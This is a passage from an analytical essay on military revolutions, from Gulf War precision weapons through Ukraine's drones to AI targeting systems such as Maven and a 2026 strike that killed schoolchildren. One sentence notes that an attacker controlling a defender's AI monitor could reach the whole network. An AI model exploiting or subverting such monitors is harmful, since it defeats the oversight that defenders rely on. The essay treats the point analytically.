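Krepinevich could object that this was the wrong test, because he defined a revolution by how technologies are combined in a new way of fighting, however fast each one improves. O'Hanlon partly concedes the point. He found it hardest to foresee how technologies would combine, and he missed the drone because it grew out of small computers and other parts that he had assessed one at a time. He also failed to anticipate how vulnerable computers would make armed forces to cyberattack, which he thinks may be the most consequential development of the period. That vulnerability supports Gray's 1996 warning about dependence on information. O'Hanlon thought 2020 to 2040 might be somewhat more revolutionary than the previous twenty years.

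Barry Watts answered the sceptics on timing in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011), which treated the revolution as real but slow to mature. He quoted Ogarkov's 1984 prediction that new technology would raise the destructive potential of conventional weapons by "at least an order of magnitude". Krepinevich gave a similar figure in 1992, which may have come from Soviet sources.

The growth in American use of guided weapons supports Watts up to a point. Guided weapons made up about 8 per cent of the munitions used in the Gulf War and about two-thirds of those that coalition aircraft dropped in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But this growth also fits O'Hanlon's view that precision strike had already arrived by 2000 and that later progress was mostly a matter of degree. The two men agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a change that takes thirty years should be called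 a revolution.

### Did the armed forces reorganise, and did it help?

For most of the 1990s, talk of a revolution ran ahead of real changes in organisation and operational concepts, Tomes (2004) writes in *Military Innovation and the Origins of the American Revolution in Military Affairs*. Budgets were falling, and an officer who called a programme outdated risked having Congress cut it. The Gulf War also made it hard to persuade people that the American military needed fixing. The air campaigns over Bosnia and Kosovo strengthened the belief that the United States could achieve its aims largely through air power, according to *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS).

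Donald Rumsfeld, who became defence secretary in 2001, made military change official policy under the name "transformation". The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 seemed to prove him right, since a much smaller force than the one used in 1991 took Baghdad in three weeks. But an insurgency followed and lasted for years, and most of the nearly 4,500 American troops who died in Iraq by the end of 2011 died after Baghdad fell. Precision weapons were no use for finding out who was planting roadside bombs or for establishing a government that Iraqis accepted.

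This is the best evidence for Gray's position, though some advocates had foreseen the problem. Mazarr (1994) warned in *The Revolution in Military Affairs* that high-technology American units might be unable to conduct guerrilla warfare. Krepinevich had made much the same point with his "Streetfighter State". The Pentagon neglected these warnings and took up the part of the theory that described fast conventional victories.

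The Army's largest attempt at transformation also failed. Future Combat Systems was a plan for a family of lighter armoured vehicles, robots and sensors joined in one network. Crews were expected to know where the enemy was and avoid its fire, so their vehicles could carry less armour. O'Hanlon had doubted a more extreme version of this idea in 2000, because he saw no trend in engines or armour that would let light vehicles replace the heavy tank. Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, cancelled the vehicles in 2009 and said their design did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan.

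The armed drone was much more successful, and little of that success came from a master plan. O'Hanlon credits the pressure of war after the attacks of September 2001, when American forces were hunting small groups of people and wanted aircraft they could risk losing.

Advocates can reply that the theory was never properly tried. In *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Krepinevich warned against taking a run of impressive American operations as proof that the revolution had arrived. A later essay, *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, argues that Washington has called for the same change under various names since 1992 and never delivered it. That may well be true, but it is an awkward defence because Krepinevich made reorganisation a condition of the revolution. If the richest military in the world could not reorganise in several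 decades, planners should expect the full benefits to come late or not at all.

### What happens when both sides can find and strike?

For thirty years the United States mostly used its precision weapons on enemies who could not strike back with similar weapons. In Ukraine after February 2022, both armies could watch the front with drones and satellites and hit much of what they saw, so both were "finders" in Krepinevich's contest between "hiders" and "finders".

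Some observers see a revolution in the result. The military historian Eliot Cohen, who wrote the introduction to Bingen's *War And Modern Battlefield* (2025), argues that war is now changing too fast to be called steady evolution. Ukraine had a few hundred drones at the start of the war and was making millions a year by 2025. So many flew over the front that vehicles could hardly move. At sea, Ukraine used unmanned boats and underwater craft to halt Russia's Black Sea Fleet, which lost more than 30 per cent of its strength. On this evidence, the 1992 assessment was right that tanks and large surface warships would become less useful.

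The argument also rests on cost. Wirtz cites an estimate by Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, that ten drones at $500 each can immobilise a $10 million Russian tank. They also write that drones destroyed two-thirds of the tanks Russia lost. Assault Breaker would have needed a ballistic missile and an airborne radar to do the same job. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, calls the combination of accuracy and large numbers "precise mass".

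Other observers see two armies adapting to each other in a war of attrition. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in February 2025 that drones worked better alongside artillery, which disrupted jamming, damaged air defences and forced infantry to take cover. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Both sides jammed the radio links used to steer drones, and both then flew drones that trailed a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. This fits the pattern of antidote and counter-antidote that Gray described, although he wrote of eras and this exchange took months.

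The supply of weapons and ammunition still mattered too. Cohen writes that in 2022 the United States made only slightly more large artillery shells in a month than Ukraine fired in a day, and Russia had to turn to North Korea and Iran for weapons. He places the truth somewhere between steady evolution and sudden change.

The war in Ukraine supports parts of both theories and contradicts others. The advocates were right that troops and vehicles in view of a sensor would be in great danger. But they also expected accurate strikes deep in enemy territory to decide wars quickly, and years of such strikes had not ended this one by the time Cohen wrote. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and destroyed long-range bombers at their bases. Wirtz attributes the raid's success more to ingenuity and daring than to the drones. The parity in guided weapons that Marshall expected seems to have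 removed much of the advantage that made the Gulf War so short.

Biddle's theory explains why soldiers in Ukraine survive by dispersing and digging in. It explains less well why either side has so seldom broken through, because he thinks a skilled attacker can advance under heavy fire. He could answer that neither army combined its tanks, infantry and artillery well enough. That answer would be hard to check, and it resembles the advocates' claim that nobody has reorganised properly.

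Wirtz regards drones as the next phase of the change that Soviet theorists identified in the 1970s, but he expects some later weapon to make them less important. He can also imagine a fully capable combined-arms force, with better sensors and its own means of destroying drones, breaking through the defence before the drones had much effect. Neither Russia nor Ukraine could try this, because neither controlled the air as the coalition had in 1991.

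## Is artificial intelligence the next military revolution?

The Pentagon was looking for a successor to precision weapons well before the full-scale war in Ukraine. In 2014 it began the Third Offset, an effort to regain a military lead over China and Russia, largely through autonomy and AI. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who led it, thought both countries were close to matching the United States in guided weapons, as Marshall had predicted. The name referred to two earlier efforts to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces, with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with programmes such as Assault Breaker in the 1970s.

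In his 2019 essay *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Christian Brose, a former Senate staff director, revived the older term and accused Washington of never delivering the change it kept calling for. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) quotes his forecast that in a world becoming "one giant sensor", hiding would be "far more difficult, if not impossible". Brose is now head of strategy at Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast.

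In 2020, China's leader, Xi Jinping, described his military's modernization as three steps. Mechanization gives the forces enough modern weapons, and "informatization" connects them and collects their data. "Intelligentization" uses AI to handle the data and automate the weapons, and Chinese writers call the resulting form of war "intelligentized warfare". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers tied to the Chinese military. Their main subject was the "kill chain", the steps from detecting a target to hitting it. One general wrote of "instant kills", and a professor at a military university hoped to open a "new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

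Soviet officers had wanted to shorten the same cycle forty years earlier. The Chinese authors also admitted that data were scarce, algorithms were inadequate and commanders understood little about AI. They wrote little about escalation or about AI systems acting outside human control.

American analysts are again reading a rival's journals, and they face some of the same difficulties as before. Wang and colleagues warn that academic articles may not reflect what the forces do. Xi has also made intelligentization a priority, which gives ambitious officers a good reason to write about it with enthusiasm, so their admissions of weakness are probably more reliable than their praise.

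### Who would gain from it?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the leader in AI to gain a decisive advantage. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he uses the Gulf War to show how a lead of twenty to thirty years in military technology can defeat a large army. He argues that AI systems able to do research could compress decades of progress into a few years, so a lead of a year or two might give as great an advantage as the coalition had in 1991.

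The Gulf War only partly supports him. In the simulations that Biddle used, American technology counted for much less against an enemy who made no serious mistakes. The coalition's weapons were also already in service and its crews already trained. A country with a short lead in AI would still have to build, test and learn to use whatever its AI systems designed, while its rival was catching up. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues more generally that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit without a plan for turning the lead into one.

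*Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, predicts that a force able to change its weapons and tactics overnight will crush one that buys equipment over several years. This implies that having the better AI model matters less than having an organisation that adapts faster.

The political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021) reject the short timetable in *Engines of Power*. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, spreads to many uses and produces benefits through changes in other technologies. They model this on electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after they had rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor, and American industry did not reach that stage until the 1920s, some forty years after the first practical dynamos.

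Armed forces were slow to adopt electricity too, and observers were bad at predicting its effects. Many expected electric death rays. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer among the best-informed on the subject, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Electricity changed war through searchlights, fire control (the aiming of guns), radio and code-breaking, and by letting factories mass-produce weapons.

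Ding and Dafoe think this sort of change favours countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology, and they compare Britain's and Russia's use of electricity before and during the First World War. Russia's army was eager to adopt it. The army paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse sets. The Russians lacked the equipment and skill to encrypt their marching orders, so the Germans could read them, and the Germans took about 100,000 prisoners. Britain, which had a much stronger electrical industry, spent the war breaking German ciphers and tracking German submarines by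 their radio signals.

Russia was also poorer than Britain overall, which might explain the gap without a special theory of electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, a narrower technology of the same period. Russia had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, some of them as good as any abroad, so they conclude that poverty and conservatism cannot be the whole explanation. The check is clever but imperfect, because submarines needed electric motors and Russia depended on Germany for the engines. Ding and Dafoe accept that one case can't establish a general law.

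They count from the early 2010s, when the current wave of AI began, and suggest that the main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, though they allow that adoption may be getting faster. An impressive use of AI in 2026 would not refute this estimate, because early uses of a technology can come long before its main effects. The French, for example, were already using electric searchlights in the siege of Paris in 1870.

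AI differs from electricity in that software is easy to copy. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that rivals can extract much of the capability of the Pentagon's systems from the public models on which they are built, without breaking into the systems themselves. The usual method is distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one.

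Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, predicted in Foreign Affairs in June 2026 that AI weapons such as Ukraine's drones would soon spread to more countries, including weaker states, and to non-state armed groups. Many Ukrainian drones can steer themselves over the last several hundred metres if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Others fly up to 600 miles without GPS by matching camera images to stored satellite pictures.

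The evidence from Ukraine is mixed. CNAS (2024) found that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because commercial innovations reached the enemy so quickly. Yet Ukraine could not fully match Russia's specialised military drones. Scharre may be right, and so may Ding and Dafoe, because they measure different things. A militia can acquire a drone that finds its own way to a target, much as Russia acquired good electric mines, and still be unable to build a million of them or redesign them every few weeks. Strong states can also use cheap weapons. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think that large numbers of expendable drones could help the United States defeat a major power that has larger forces.

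### Nine times better and still outnumbered

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND paper from January 2026, examines how AI could change the contests between cheap and expensive weapons, hiding and finding, central and local command, and cyberattack and cyberdefence (Burdette 2026).

The study draws on equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, which summarises the study, gives the example of 300 autonomous fighters facing 950 simpler drones, with each fighter nine times as effective as a drone. Under Lanchester's "square law", a force's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

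The drones have a strength of 950² = 902,500 and the fighters have 9 × 300² = 810,000, so the fighters lose. When the last fighter is gone, the number of surviving drones is the square root of the difference, 92,500, or about 304. The fighters destroy roughly two drones for each fighter lost. They would destroy nine for each loss only while the two sides had equal numbers.

RAND researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. A country could therefore buy 4.7 robotic fighters for the price of one J-20, and by the square law those numbers would cancel a 22-fold advantage in individual quality. The researchers doubt that anyone could achieve a quality advantage far beyond nine to one against a capable enemy, which was roughly the margin of Germany's jet fighter, the Me 262, over the American P-51 Mustang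 in 1945.

This result is sensitive, however, to the law's assumptions that every unit can fire at every enemy unit, that fire is continuous, and that all the drones are present from the start. The following cases keep the same aircraft and change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Strength of drones | Strength of fighters | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 950 drones fight together | 902,500 | 810,000 | Drones, with about 304 left |
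| 51 drones never arrive | 808,201 | 810,000 | Fighters |
| Drones arrive in two equal waves | 225,625 per wave | 810,000 at the start | Fighters, with about 200 left |
| The battle breaks up into single duels | 950 | 2,700 | Fighters |

In the last case, a force's strength rises only in proportion to its numbers, because the drones cannot all fight at once. Losing 51 drones before the battle means losing about 5 per cent of the force. In early 2025, most of Ukraine's small attack drones were failing to reach their targets. The fighters might also carry missiles that outrange the drones, and then the drones would never get to shoot. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, pairs Lanchester's laws with Wayne Hughes's salvo equations, which suit missile combat better because they treat weapons as arriving in bursts.

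The square law is a good reason to doubt that a small, superb air force is always the best purchase, but it can't be used to predict who would win. A country that wanted to exploit it would have to keep its drones cheap and connected and deliver them all at once, which is most of the difficulty.

### Why hiding might keep pace with finding

Others take Brose's idea of a giant sensor seriously. *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, the Arms Control Association's review of a book by RAND study co-author Edward Geist, cites the arms control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller's fear that AI could let an enemy track mobile missiles and submarines. Nuclear deterrence depends on those weapons staying hidden.

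Geist and his colleagues think hiding can survive, partly for a mathematical reason. To "see everything", a computer must decide which reports from different sensors refer to the same object. If three sensors each report ten vehicles, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports. Most of the data will also be irrelevant, noisy or deliberately false, as War on the Rocks explained when it published RAND's *Military Deception* (2019). The essay, which answered a call for ideas from a national AI commission that Work co-chaired, predicted that deception would be one of AI's best military uses.

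Problems of this kind are "NP-hard", meaning that no known method finds the best answer efficiently in every case. But a targeting system can often work with a good guess, and most cases are easier than the worst one. The stronger reason is that no computer, however capable, can analyse information that its sensors never collected.

The study describes a hypothetical "fog of war machine", software that runs deception as a continuous campaign. It would move real units while satellites were out of view, direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic and occasionally reveal a real unit to make the fakes more believable. Commanders have usually left such work to gifted amateurs, as in the Allied deceptions before D-Day. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports that American officials already find the information environment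 "much less transparent" than before and expect AI to make this worse.

Hiding is also difficult, however. A decoy may have to fool a camera, a radar and a heat sensor at once, and the side using it has to know roughly what the enemy can see. Near the front in Ukraine, forces searching for targets have had the advantage over those trying to hide. The study's argument is more convincing for missile launchers and headquarters spread over a large country, where sensors are sparser and there are more places to put a decoy.

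The authors expect AI to change command less than enthusiasts hope. Headquarters and front-line units each know things the other doesn't, and faster thinking does not remove that gap, so they expect senior officers to keep setting objectives and leaving the methods to local units. In cyberspace, AI could help defenders by removing flaws from software before anyone uses it, but an attacker who took control of a defender's AI monitor could reach the whole network.

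### The technology and the weapons

In an earlier article, CSET applied Krepinevich's four elements to AI and came to a cautious conclusion. The technology was advancing quickly but brittle outside the conditions it was trained in. Armed forces were building it into many systems without transforming any of them. Neither the United States nor China had reorganised its military because of AI, and their operational concepts had hardly changed.

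The first two judgements now look dated. Drones that finish an attack without a pilot have worked in wartime against an enemy trying to jam them. The Pentagon depends so heavily on commercial models that access to them became a political fight. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon demanded use of Anthropic's model Claude without guardrails, while the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about weapons that would choose on their own whom to kill. Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, puts the Pentagon's recent spending on new technologies in the tens of billions of dollars.

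Maven, a system supplied by the software company Palantir, has attracted the most attention. It combines video, radar, intercepted signals and other data to help staff find and choose targets. It helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026).

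On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Arquilla (2026) writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that the targeting data predated the school, which had opened a decade earlier beside a Revolutionary Guard site, and that nobody checked recent satellite images. Newsweek reported that American officials blamed old intelligence, warnings that had been ignored and too much reliance on AI. According to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, and Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, the model had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

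Both explanations could be true. An outdated database can mislead a staff that uses no AI. But when a system proposes targets faster than people can check them, an outdated entry is more likely to go unnoticed, and the fault lies as much in how the work is organized as in the software.

A thousand targets in a day is nearly seven times the 150 that coalition aircraft could hit on the first day of the Gulf War. The attackers could select, approve and deliver strikes at a rate that would have overwhelmed the staffs of 1991. AI's contribution is harder to judge, because planners can prepare target lists long before a war, the number of available aircraft and missiles also affects the pace of strikes, and there was no similar campaign without Maven for comparison.

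Arquilla gives an average of about 500 targets a day for the opening weeks and calculates that this left just under three minutes to consider each. The calculation assumes that one team handled them in sequence. Many teams working at once could have spent much longer on each target, so the average is weak evidence of how carefully anyone looked. His worry is easier to defend for the US Air Force's stated ambition of 1,000 targets an hour, because human approval at that pace would probably become a formality. Marshall's staff had warned of this risk in 1995.

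The rate also does not show that the targets were worth hitting. Arquilla thinks the air campaign failed for the same reason as earlier attempts to win by bombing. Gray's distinction between warfare and war applies here too.

### New methods and new organisations

Most current plans for AI would make an existing method faster. The Chinese articles on kill chains and the American target of 1,000 strikes an hour both amount to a faster version of Ogarkov's reconnaissance-strike complex. CSET found a more original idea in Chinese writing about the "cognitive" domain, where AI would help manipulate an enemy's perceptions and psychology, but classed it as long-term thinking. The RAND study recommends that American forces build operational concepts around "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Krepinevich wanted this kind of thinking in 1992, but the recommendation remains a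 proposal. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project called Swarm Forge, in which combat units and technologists are to look for new ways of fighting with and against AI.

Organisation has changed least. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that both armed services committees in Congress, in their versions of the 2026 defence act, ordered new cross-functional teams for AI. Those teams would do useful work managing and assessing models, but they would not be a new kind of fighting unit, as the panzer division was.

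Some evidence suggests that a deeper change would help. In an analysis published by The Republic of Agora (2025), small staffs using AI agents consistently produced more workable options than large traditional staffs, and did so faster. Krepinevich had hoped that cutting layers of command would bring similar benefits. The small staffs would need far more computing power, and officers able to audit the AI agents' advice and take over when the network failed.

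The US Air Force shows how a service can buy the technology without changing its structure. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes a plan for thousands of autonomous aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters, under the command of the pilots. This may be sensible while the machines are unproven, but it also protects the position of the people who run the service. In an earlier case, the US Navy took about fifteen years to absorb radio because its senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.
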